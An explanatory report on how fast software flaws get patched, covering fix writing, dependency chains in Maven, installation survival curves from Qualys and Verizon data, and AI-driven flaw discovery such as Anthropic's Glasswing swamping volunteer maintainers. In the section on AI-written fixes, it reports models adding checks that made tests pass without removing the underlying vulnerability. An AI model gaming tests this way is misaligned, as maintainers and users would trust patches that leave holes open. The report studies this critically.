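# How patchable software really is: slow patch adoption and systems that cannot be patched

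## What it takes to fix a software flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software, hardware or design that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. A patch, or fix, is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Makers of phones, browsers and operating systems send out patches constantly, often without the user noticing. The US government's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) classes patching as preventive maintenance. As with other maintenance, some owners do it promptly and others put it off for years.

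How quickly and widely software gets patched has become an issue in AI policy because of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot recall such a model. If it helps people break into computers, the lasting harm depends partly on whether defenders can fix the flaws afterwards. People in the debate often assume that defenders can, or at least that fixing the flaws is easier than protecting a population against a new biological virus.

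### The assumption and its denial

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the fullest statement of the assumption that software flaws are easy to fix. They asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers, and found that disclosing software flaws often favors defense. They wrote that patches are "often easy to create", frequently within weeks, and that they "fully resolve the vulnerability". Patches are also easy to distribute, since much downloaded software updates itself over the internet and a website's owner can change the code in one place. They contrasted this with research on making pathogens. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so publication may lead to no useful defense.

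They were, however, warning AI researchers not to apply the lesson from software to AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied their reasoning to the debate over open models and tentatively concluded that releasing AI openly favors attackers more than releasing ordinary software does. Both works used the optimistic view of patching as a premise in an argument for caution about AI, and neither set out to test it.

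Later versions of this argument are more guarded. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) write in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that people can often analyze and patch software flaws "on compressed schedules", whereas assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months. This comparison is narrow because it sets patching against risk assessment, not against making a vaccine. They also report that about 50 partners of the AI company Anthropic used its Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and they warn that discovery on that scale can outpace repair.

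In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the balance between attack and defense "may be more tractable in cyber", and he sees some hope that defense could keep up, given proper investment. He is gloomier about biology because pathogens spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require somebody to organize large numbers of people quickly. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* adds that a computer's owner can choose another operating system and a human being cannot. Both points are fair, but Amodei's argument about organization also applies to some software. Where a patch does not install itself, somebody has to get many owners to act, and a computer worm, like a virus, can spread on its own before they do.

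*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that critical infrastructure often suffers from "patch lag", with software going unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems must run without interruption, some depend on software whose developer has gone out of business, and some work only with particular old programs. The paper makes an exception for software that is updated frequently, such as Google's Chrome browser. The passage gives no figures for how many systems lag or by how much.

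Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, argues that attackers have much the same AI tools as defenders, so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before anyone can deploy patches. Mozilla reported that the AI model Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but the draft does not count this as a counterexample because Mozilla had early access to the model, which most software makers did not. The draft predicts that attackers will be ahead in the short term, but allows that the supply of defects may be finite and that AI could eventually clear them out.

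### The basic terms

Unpack, an invented example, is a small, free library that expands compressed data. A library is code that other programs include so that their authors don't have to write it again. Every compressed file starts with the length of its contents, and Unpack reserves that much memory without checking that the length is correct. If the stated length is 100 bytes but the file contains 5,000, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever is stored next to it. With some skill, an attacker can choose what gets written there and make the machine run the attacker's own commands.

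The missing check is the vulnerability. The doctored file is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Researchers often build a demonstration exploit, called a proof of concept, to show a software maker that the problem is real.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a real flaw disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, which also came from trusting a length that the other party had declared. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups can all obtain the authority to assign numbers. A vulnerability instance is one vulnerability on one machine. Because a CVE covers a flaw wherever it occurs, a single CVE can have millions of instances.

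If attackers use Unpack's flaw before a fix is available, the flaw is a zero-day. Once the flaw is public, usually with a fix, it is an n-day. The same doctored file still works against every machine running the old version, but defenders can now usually prevent the attack by installing the fix.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action for owners to take. Scanning for a flaw or publishing a proof of concept does not count as exploitation, but a deliberate attack on a decoy machine does, even if it fails. In *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*, Poireault (2026) reported that CISA added six flaws in Microsoft, Linux, Red Hat and Citrix products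 on August 26, 2026. As of December 5, 2026, an unofficial tracker, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, counted 1,814 entries with a due date.

Those dates bind only federal civilian agencies. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer directive that requires the agencies to set their timelines according to risk. CISA's criteria exclude flaws for which owners can take no clear action, so the catalog overrepresents flaws that have a remedy, which limits its use as evidence about patching.

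Firmware is software stored in a device to run the device's hardware, such as the program in a home router that directs traffic between the household and the internet. An embedded system is a computer built into another product, such as a router, an infusion pump, or the controller that opens and closes valves in a factory. Few people think of these products as computers that need updates.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

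Suppose a researcher feeds malformed files to Unpack, sees it crash and traces the crash to the missing check. Others may know about the flaw too. Educated Guesswork notes that software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI tools. If two researchers can find a flaw independently, an attacker can find it too. Before such tools existed, Shevlane and Dafoe thought attackers were likely to learn of software flaws even without publication, because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

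The researcher then privately reports the flaw to the two volunteers who maintain Unpack and attaches her proof of concept so they can reproduce the crash. An authorized body reserves a CVE number, but the public entry has no content yet.

Writing the fix takes the volunteers an afternoon. They add a line that compares the declared length with the real one and rejects the file if the two differ. They confirm that the doctored file now does nothing and that ordinary files still open. The repair would be harder if other programs relied on the faulty behavior, because the new line would break them and the volunteers would have to find another fix.

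With the release of version 2.4 the CVE entry becomes public, and the position of everyone still running version 2.3 gets worse. An attacker can compare the two versions and see which line changed. HealthITSecurity's *NIST Highlights Enterprise Patch Management in Latest Guidance* quotes the government guide to the effect that risk usually rises once a flaw is publicly known, since attackers become more likely to write exploits for it. (NIST is the US standards institute that publishes the guide.)

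But hardly anyone runs Unpack by itself. A browser maker, a manufacturer of factory controllers and a router company have each copied it into their own products, perhaps years ago. Each company has to learn of the new version, add it to its products, test them and release an update. A company may not know that it ships Unpack if the library came inside another component. Until the company releases that update, its customers have nothing to install, even though the volunteers have already fixed the flaw.

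The patch then has to be installed, one machine at a time. According to HealthITSecurity, the NIST guide calls for organizations to schedule the deployment and to test and validate the patch beforehand, and it acknowledges that immediate patching can be unrealistic. This caution is reasonable because, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out, updates can require downtime and a faulty one can cause widespread outages. The paper expects AI to help defenders more by speeding up the testing of updates than by speeding up their development. If that is right, a model that writes patches in seconds would speed up a step that is already fairly short.

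Last, somebody has to check that the patch worked. After the organization sends it out, the update may fail halfway, wait for a restart that nobody performs, or miss a machine that isn't in the inventory. An older NIST guide, *Creating a Program to Manage Security Patches and Vulnerabilities*, recommends scanning the network and the individual machines to verify the repair.

The share of machines that get fixed shrinks at each step. If the companies behind 80 percent of the affected machines adopt the new version of Unpack, and owners install it on 90 percent of those, then 72 percent of the affected machines are fixed (0.8 × 0.9). The other 28 percent remain vulnerable to the doctored file, even though the patch itself works.

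### Three meanings of "patchable"

Calling a system patchable may mean that somebody can write a fix, that the fix can reach the device, or that the device actually runs it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework already largely separates these meanings. They ask whether an effective solution exists, and in particular whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or could be fixed with a superficial change. They ask separately how hard it is to spread the solution, which depends on whether one party can impose it centrally and on how readily individuals adopt it. Much of the apparent conflict between their account of software and that of Hendrycks and colleagues comes from the difference between writing a fix and getting it installed, since a power station may not have installed a patch that was easy to write.

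Sometimes nobody can write a satisfactory fix. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, hardware flaws may have no easy patch, and a software change that deals with one may reduce performance or convenience. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case from physical security in which a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He saw no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of replacing the lock system.

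Unpack's flaw is easy to fix in this sense, so any difference between the three products that contain it arises later. The browser does best because its maker has a team that watches for new versions of the libraries it uses, builds a release within days and sends it to users automatically. Most copies update without anyone having to decide anything, though a user who never restarts the browser may keep running the old code. Shevlane and Dafoe had this kind of software in mind, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept their point about it by making an exception for Chrome.

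The factory controller's manufacturer is still in business, adopts version 2.4 and offers new firmware for download. A technician could load it in an hour, but that would mean stopping a process that runs day and night. The plant's engineers also need to know that the new version will still work with a twenty-year-old program on the operators' screens. So they wait for the next planned shutdown, or decide that updating is riskier than leaving the flaw in place. Until the controller runs the new firmware, attackers can still exploit the flaw.

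The process fails earlier for the discontinued router. The volunteers' one-line repair would work on it too, but the router accepts only firmware that its maker has approved, and the maker has stopped producing any. An owner who reads the CVE entry and wants to act at once therefore has no update to install. Automatic updating, which did so much for the browser, can't help for the same reason.

CISA requires federal agencies to remove a product from their networks if it has reached the end of its life or cannot otherwise be updated. Removing it closes the hole, but the agency then has to buy and install a new device. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software, which users can update fairly easily, with physical hardware such as locks, which is costly to change. A router with no maker to update it is like the hardware in this respect.

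## From a reported flaw to a released fix

Unpack's volunteers needed only an afternoon because they had one well-documented report and a simple repair to make. Maintainers of real projects may have dozens of reports waiting, and some flaws have taken them months to fix.

### Triage, writing, testing and release

The work starts with triage. A maintainer tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a vulnerability, judges how serious it is and checks whether somebody has already reported it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, adds questions that maintainers are best placed to answer, such as whether anyone can reach the faulty code and whether the attack is one the project tries to defend against. For instance, if a program crashes only when its own administrator gives it a bad settings file, the maintainer may treat this as an ordinary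 bug, since an administrator could do worse damage without exploiting it.

A wrong report can take as long to assess as a right one. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said it took hours to check five supposedly confirmed findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low.

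To write a fix, the developer has to find the exact cause of the flaw. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) explains that the developer must identify every condition that triggers the flaw, then write code that removes the flaw while keeping everything the program is supposed to do. Developers then rerun the program's existing tests, a step called regression testing, to see whether the change has broken something that used to work. If it has, they write another version.

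The finished fix may then wait for a release date. If fixes become ready at random times, they wait six weeks on average when a company publishes updates every three months, and about two weeks when it publishes them monthly. The Next Web reported that Oracle had switched from quarterly to monthly updates in response to the surge in flaws found by AI. Under the disclosure convention described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch appears within that period, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

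### How long fixes took before AI tools

Open-source developers used to write most security fixes before the public learned of the flaws. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2018), which reports research first published in 2017, Li and Paxson matched 3,094 CVEs to 4,080 code changes in 682 projects. They estimated when each flaw became public from the dates on linked web pages. In 78 percent of cases, the fix was already in the project's code by then. Lohn and Jackson later used this figure in a model of the race between patching and exploitation.

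The 78 percent excludes flaws that nobody ever fixed, because Li and Paxson built their sample by following links from CVE entries to the changes that fixed them. Maintainers also commonly hold back the announcement until a fix is ready, so a flaw could take a year to fix in private and still count among the 78 percent. A change in the project's code doesn't help users until it appears in a release, and in the meantime attackers and anyone else can read the code if the project is open source.

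Huang and colleagues measured how long patches took to come out for 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs, including the Apache web server and the SQLite database. Averaged over the five programs, a patch came out 52 days after disclosure, which in this study could mean the date of the bug report. Of the patches, 43 percent arrived within a week and 33 percent took more than a month.

Bug reports for 21 of the flaws made it possible to divide the time to an accepted patch into three stages: triage, before the first attempted patch; writing, from the first attempt to the last; and regression testing, from the last attempt to its acceptance. Nine of the 21 flaws needed between two and six attempts. One flaw in the file server ProFTPD took five attempts over 96 days, and a tester was still reporting a new bug near the end. Among the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to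 write, writing accounted for 89 percent of the time.

That last figure probably overstates how long the writing took, because when a test exposed a fault in a patch, the days spent testing it and waiting for the next attempt all counted as writing. Twelve of the 21 patches worked the first time, so their writing time was zero by definition. Shevlane and Dafoe's remark that patches are often easy to create therefore fits a little over half of this small sample. For the rest, writing and testing were hard to separate, and the faster testing that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* expects from AI would have shortened both.

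Users can do little to protect themselves while they wait for a fix. In a related sample that added Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office, Huang and colleagues found that only about 25 percent of flaws had a configuration setting that could switch off the faulty code. These settings often disabled useful functions too.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

AI models have recently become very good at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. The company also scans open-source projects itself and reports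 what it finds.

By May 22, Anthropic wrote that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast flaws could be found. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, compared with 52 days in the older study. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were patched by then, and the average presumably covers just those 75, which leaves out the slower repairs.

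By November 2, the number of candidate flaws had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent of those real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and 629 of those findings had patches.

Critics cite a lower number of fixes. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) gives a count of 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The count comes from Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calls the project's record "a staggering failure" and notes that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since September.

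However, the number of flaws with patches is 629, not 217. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream", the label on the 629, as meaning that a patch landed after the report. ("Upstream" refers to the original project, as opposed to the products that copy its code.) The page doesn't define "fixed". Anthropic names the affected project in the ledger only once the disclosure period has ended, and Garrity could sort September's fixed entries by project, so "fixed" probably means patched and already public. The 217 and the 4,866 add up to 5,083, within four of the total that Anthropic says it has reported, so about 400 of the 629 patched flaws must be among the 4,866.

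Many of the reports were recent. In early September Garrity counted 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported and not marked fixed. By November there were 4,866, so at least 2,770 of them, or 57 percent, had been added in about two months. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a finding is published. The dates are approximate because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

Openwall (2026), a security site, preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which lets readers follow the trend. The table's September total for reports is the sum of Garrity's counts of reported and fixed entries.

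| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between September and November the number of patched flaws grew by half, while the number of reports more than doubled. Maintainers were fixing far more than the 15 flaws in Garrity's comparison, but they were still falling behind.

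Some of the findings that maintainers were falling behind on were not worth fixing. Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without an outside review, sometimes at their request. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, although Poireault describes the reported findings as validated. Stenberg received 45 such reports about curl. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, he had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine.

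Duplicate reports made more work for maintainers. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates, which it defines as repeats of its own findings. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these had already gone out to maintainers, who then had to work out for themselves that two reports described the same bug. Garrity took the duplicates as evidence that other researchers were finding the flaws first, but that reading doesn't match Anthropic's definition.

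Maintainers have begun to limit the attention they give to reports. Since October 26, according to KIberblick, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because there were too many to handle privately. This saves work, but attackers can read about those flaws before a fix exists. Anthropic now offers unreviewed reports only to projects that sign up for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot.

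Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, in which somebody cross-checks every finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can follow. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures are KIberblick's own account of its service, and 120 findings are far easier to check than 38,000. Still, the results suggest that a low repair rate can result from poor reports as well as from maintainers' limited capacity.

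Companies that repair their own code have done better than volunteers, and most of that work doesn't appear in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Mythos findings in Firefox 150. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A company with paid engineers and its own release system can evidently write and ship fixes in very large numbers.

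The public list of vulnerabilities has grown accordingly. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by November 9, and Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of its total, so the ledger covers a small part of the increase. A higher CVE count means more updates for everyone downstream to test and install, though it doesn't by itself mean slower repair, since many entries appear together with a patch.

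### Fixes written by AI

If AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, an obvious response is to have AI write repairs too. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Anthropic reported that in the three weeks after the tool's release, Claude Opus 4.7 helped users patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The company attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, without going through volunteer maintainers or coordinated disclosure. It did not report how many of the patches later proved incomplete.

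A test by researchers at the password-manager company 1Password was much less encouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to fix six complex, high-impact CVEs. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they supplied, and how the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration with repeated checks. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known attack route and introduced no errors into the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate.

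The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the cause. In Unpack's case, such a check could reject any file that gives its length as 100 bytes. This would block the researcher's doctored file, so the test would pass, but an attacker could get around it by changing the stated length to 101.

The six flaws were deliberately hard, and some scenarios gave the models wrong or incomplete information, so the results are weak evidence about routine repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. But a plausible patch that doesn't close the hole may lead maintainers to believe they are finished and tell their users so. To avoid this, they have to review each patch carefully, which takes the same scarce attention as triage.

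For now, people are still responsible for that review. In August, The Next Web (2026) described an Anthropic scanning program in which a person must approve every patch before anyone applies it. The company was also putting $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and for automating it. In March, the Linux Foundation had announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies to help maintainers triage and repair incoming flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Grants can pay for maintainers' time, which is in shorter supply than the computing that credits buy.

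### Passing a fix on to dependent software

Researchers can use Maven, a public registry of Java libraries, to measure how quickly other software adopts a library's fix, because each library's entry lists the libraries it depends on.

*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) followed 3,362 CVEs through the registry. For 81.6 percent of them, a patch came out before the CVE was published, which is close to Li and Paxson's result. In 63 percent of the recorded adoptions, a patch was available before the CVE became public, but the library that depended on the patched code adopted it only afterwards, with a median delay of 151 days. Where the CVE became public before a patch existed, the median delay was 249 days.

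The 151 days are counted from the patch's release, when some developers would not have known that the new version fixed a security flaw, so they look slower to react than they were. Other choices in the study make adoption look faster than it was. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif stopped counting at a library's last vulnerable release, which comes before its first repaired one, and their categories cover only libraries that eventually adopted the patch.

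Delays grow when libraries depend on one another in a chain. Suppose an application uses library A, which uses library B, which uses Unpack 2.3. In Maven, 99 percent of references to a library name a single preferred version instead of a range of acceptable ones, according to *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023). The application therefore keeps using Unpack 2.3 after 2.4 is released. B's maintainers have to change the version number and publish a new B, and then A's maintainers have to do the same with A. If B's maintainers have lost interest, the application's developer has to notice the problem and override the version by hand.

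The 2023 study traced this effect for Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j that became public in 2021. After three months, 65 percent of affected libraries were still vulnerable in their latest version, and it took 308 days for that share to fall to half. Fifteen months after disclosure, developers were still publishing new versions that contained the flaw, and 94 percent of these depended on Log4j only through another library. The study also checked popular Java projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 392 of the 973 that used Log4j's core library still used a vulnerable version.

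Most flaws get less attention than Log4Shell did. By April 2023, 59 percent of the Maven vulnerabilities in the study still affected more than half of their downstream libraries. Only about 9 percent had disappeared from the latest version of every downstream library.

The 9 percent figure reflects a very strict standard, because a single abandoned library with no users is enough to keep a vulnerability on the list. A library can also contain Log4j without running the vulnerable part, and the researchers consider this more likely the further down the chain it sits. A few unpatched libraries affect the 59 percent figure much less, but it also counts libraries regardless of how many people use them or whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

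Some of this delay is avoidable. The same researchers built a tool called Ranger, which works out which newer versions of a library are compatible and replaces the single version number with a safe range. Downstream projects can then receive patched versions without anyone editing each project in the dependency chain. In the researchers' evaluation, Ranger automatically repaired 90 percent of the vulnerable downstream projects. But developers name single versions because Maven libraries often release updates that break the programs using them. A developer who accepts new versions automatically has to trust the compatibility checks to catch those updates.

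## How fast released fixes get installed

Once the browser maker and the controller manufacturer have released versions with the Unpack fix, the remaining delay depends on whoever runs the machines. Security firms and academics measure that delay by checking the same machines repeatedly and noting when a flaw disappears. Their main results range from nine days to several months, partly because some software updates itself and partly because the researchers count different things.

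### How a survival curve works

A survival curve shows the share of vulnerability instances still open at each time after a starting date. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive after a diagnosis. In patching, a curve that falls quickly is good because it means vulnerabilities are being closed quickly.

To draw a curve of the share of machines still unpatched, an analyst chooses a starting date, such as the day a patch came out, and lists the machines that have the flaw. If 100 machines run the flawed Unpack 2.3 and their owners update 40 of them in the first week, the curve drops from 100 to 60 percent.

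Machines that disappear from view complicate the count. Suppose that after the first week the owners throw out ten of the remaining 60 machines, and in the second week they update 25 of the 50 that are left. Counting the ten missing machines as fixed would put the curve at 25 percent, and counting them as open would put it at 35. The usual method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, leaves them out from the moment they disappear. Half of the 50 observed machines stayed open during the second week, so the curve falls to half its previous level, or 30 percent. As a formula, the share still open after week t is

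S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

where n is the number of machines open and under observation at the start of each week, and d is the number that owners fix during it. In the example this gives (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 25/50) = 0.3.

The half-life is the time at which the curve reaches 50 percent. If the curve flattens above zero, the remaining share is the unpatched tail. Two flaws can have the same half-life and very different tails.

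Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document, is an example of the long tail in patching. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracked it across more than 6,000 organizations, which had about 400 vulnerable machines each on average. A week after disclosure, 79 percent of the machines were still vulnerable. That fell to 57 percent after two weeks and 42 percent after 23 days, so it took between two and three weeks to fix half of them. About 90 of the 400 machines were still vulnerable on day 55, and 15 after a year.

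The area under the curve measures total exposure, the sum of the days each machine stayed vulnerable. Qualys counts roughly 20,800 machine-days from disclosure onward for the average organization. About 70 percent of them came after day 23, when the organization had already fixed more than half of its machines.

### Known exploited flaws, 2022 to 2025

The largest measurement of this kind appears in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon. Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, supplied 1.01 billion records from its customers and published a fuller analysis as an appendix to its own report. Each record is one instance of a flaw in CISA's KEV catalog. The records cover four years, each running from November to October, and the time to patch is measured from the day CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

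| Cycle ending in | Instances | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

In every cycle, 60 to 70 percent of instances were still open after a week. Owners closed most instances within a month, but the share still open at day 28 rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, which undid the previous year's improvement. By interpolation, the time taken to close half of the instances rose from just under two weeks to about two and a half. The 2022 cycle is harder to compare because CISA had only just started the catalog.

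In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), head of threat research at Qualys, blames volume, arguing that organizations worked as fast as before while the number of instances grew 7.7-fold in four years. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the number of instances also more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, yet the curve improved that year.

The number of instances is also a poor measure of patching work. A single monthly Windows update can close several instances on one machine, and a company can send it to thousands of machines at once. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median organization in Verizon's study had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11. That is a 45 percent increase, while the number of instances in the Qualys data grew by 78 percent. The main Qualys report attributes the growth in instances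 partly to wider coverage of organizations, whereas the appendix attributes it mainly to more instances per organization.

The appendix also measures patching from when a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine. Measured this way, the share of instances still open after a week rose only from 58.3 percent in 2024 to 60.2 percent in 2025, compared with a rise from 60.0 to 68.1 percent when measured from the KEV listing. Most of the decline in first-week patching therefore seems to have come from owners finding flaws later or patching fewer of them before the listing. Qualys reports that owners fixed 12.1 percent of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6 percent.

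Even the best organizations fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV instances in the first week after detection, which Verizon's report suggests may be close to a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching. The report's lead author, Alex Pinto, said at a presentation covered in IT Brew's *By the numbers* that patching faster was impossible at current volumes, and he recommended defenses such as dividing up networks. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA section chief now at the security company runZero (2026), agrees that no sizable organization can realistically patch every KEV vulnerability quickly with today's tools.

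But the share of instances closed in the first week stayed near 40 percent in all four cycles, even as the number of instances grew nearly eightfold. If teams could handle only a fixed number of patches, that share should have fallen sharply. Unless organizations added staff or automation at a similar rate, fixed schedules for testing and installation seem to explain the limit better than overwhelmed staff. Organizations can change their schedules, so the limit is less firm than the comparison with light implies.

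### How permanent is the 9 percent tail?

In the 2025 cycle, about 47 million instances, or 9 percent, were still open after a year. Qualys calls them "structural residue" that owners will not fix through their normal procedures. As evidence, it cites the small drop in the open share, from 9.7 percent on day 280 to 9.0 percent on day 364.

That flatness may be partly an artifact. The cycle ended in October 2025 and the appendix came out in May 2026, so Qualys could not have tracked a flaw listed in September 2025 for 364 days. It counts 47.3 million instances as open on day 364 and 47.1 million as open when its observation ended. The closeness of these figures suggests that it counted instances as still open on day 364 if it had not yet seen them close. Qualys acknowledges the shorter observation but thinks it makes the tail look slightly better than it is. If it did count instances this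 way, any that owners closed later would make the tail look worse than it is.

The older cycles give a better idea of what happens after a year. In the 2024 cycle, the number of open instances fell from 15.1 million on day 364 to 10.7 million at the end of observation. It fell from 8.8 to 4.9 million in the 2023 cycle and from 12.3 to 7.6 million in the 2022 cycle. If the two counts cover the same instances, owners later closed 29 to 44 percent of the instances still open after a year. At the last count, about 4 percent of all instances from 2023 and 2024 were still open, as were 11 percent of those from 2022.

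The report has a second curve for 2025, based on the calendar year and critical KEV vulnerabilities. On that curve, 11.9 percent of instances were still open after 90 days, compared with 20.6 percent after 91 days in the appendix. Qualys says figures may differ slightly because the twelve-month windows differ, but this difference is not slight. The percentages evidently depend on how the company selects its records, although both curves fall fast at first and then slowly.

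Qualys sells the automated patching system that its report recommends, so it has a commercial interest in showing that manual patching has failed. Its customers pay to have their machines scanned, so they are probably more careful than the average computer owner, and the data hardly cover households or machines that nobody scans. The company also excluded records that customers had marked as ignored, which could hide flaws they had decided not to fix. KEV vulnerabilities get more attention than ordinary ones because attackers are known to use them. The customer sample, the excluded records and the focus on KEV vulnerabilities would all make patching look faster than it is in general.

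Data from Tenable, a competing security software vendor, look worse. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the machines with KEV vulnerabilities were unremediated, with the highest rate in development tools. Tenable doesn't say how long after disclosure it measured this, so the result can't be plotted on the same curve.

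### Nine days, 43 days and 26 percent

Qualys reports that the median time from detection to closure was nine days in 2025. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for full resolution and says that organizations fully remediated only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Which cases it includes | Source |
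|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Median time to close a flaw on one machine after detecting it | Only instances that owners closed | Qualys |
| 91% | Instances closed by the end of observation | All instances | Qualys |
| 43 days | Median time for an organization to patch a vulnerability fully | Apparently only vulnerabilities that organizations finished patching | Verizon |
| 26% | Vulnerabilities that organizations patched fully | All KEV vulnerabilities that organizations had to patch | Verizon |

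Suppose a company has Unpack's flaw on 100 machines. It updates half of them within nine days, so its median time to close an instance is nine days. Within 40 days it has closed 99 percent of its instances, but it has missed a laptop in a cupboard. If somebody finds and updates the laptop on day 43, the company has fully remediated the vulnerability in 43 days. Otherwise, the vulnerability is among the 74 percent that organizations did not fully remediate.

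Even when only a small share of machines are unpatched, most vulnerabilities can remain open on at least one machine. If each of a company's 14 affected machines independently had a 91 percent chance of getting a fix, all 14 would get it only 27 percent of the time (0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27). This calculation is simplified, because a company that forgets one server often forgets several.

Like the nine-day figure, the 43-day median almost certainly leaves out the worst cases. Organizations never finished patching 74 percent of the vulnerabilities, so if all of them were counted, the median vulnerability would have no completion date.

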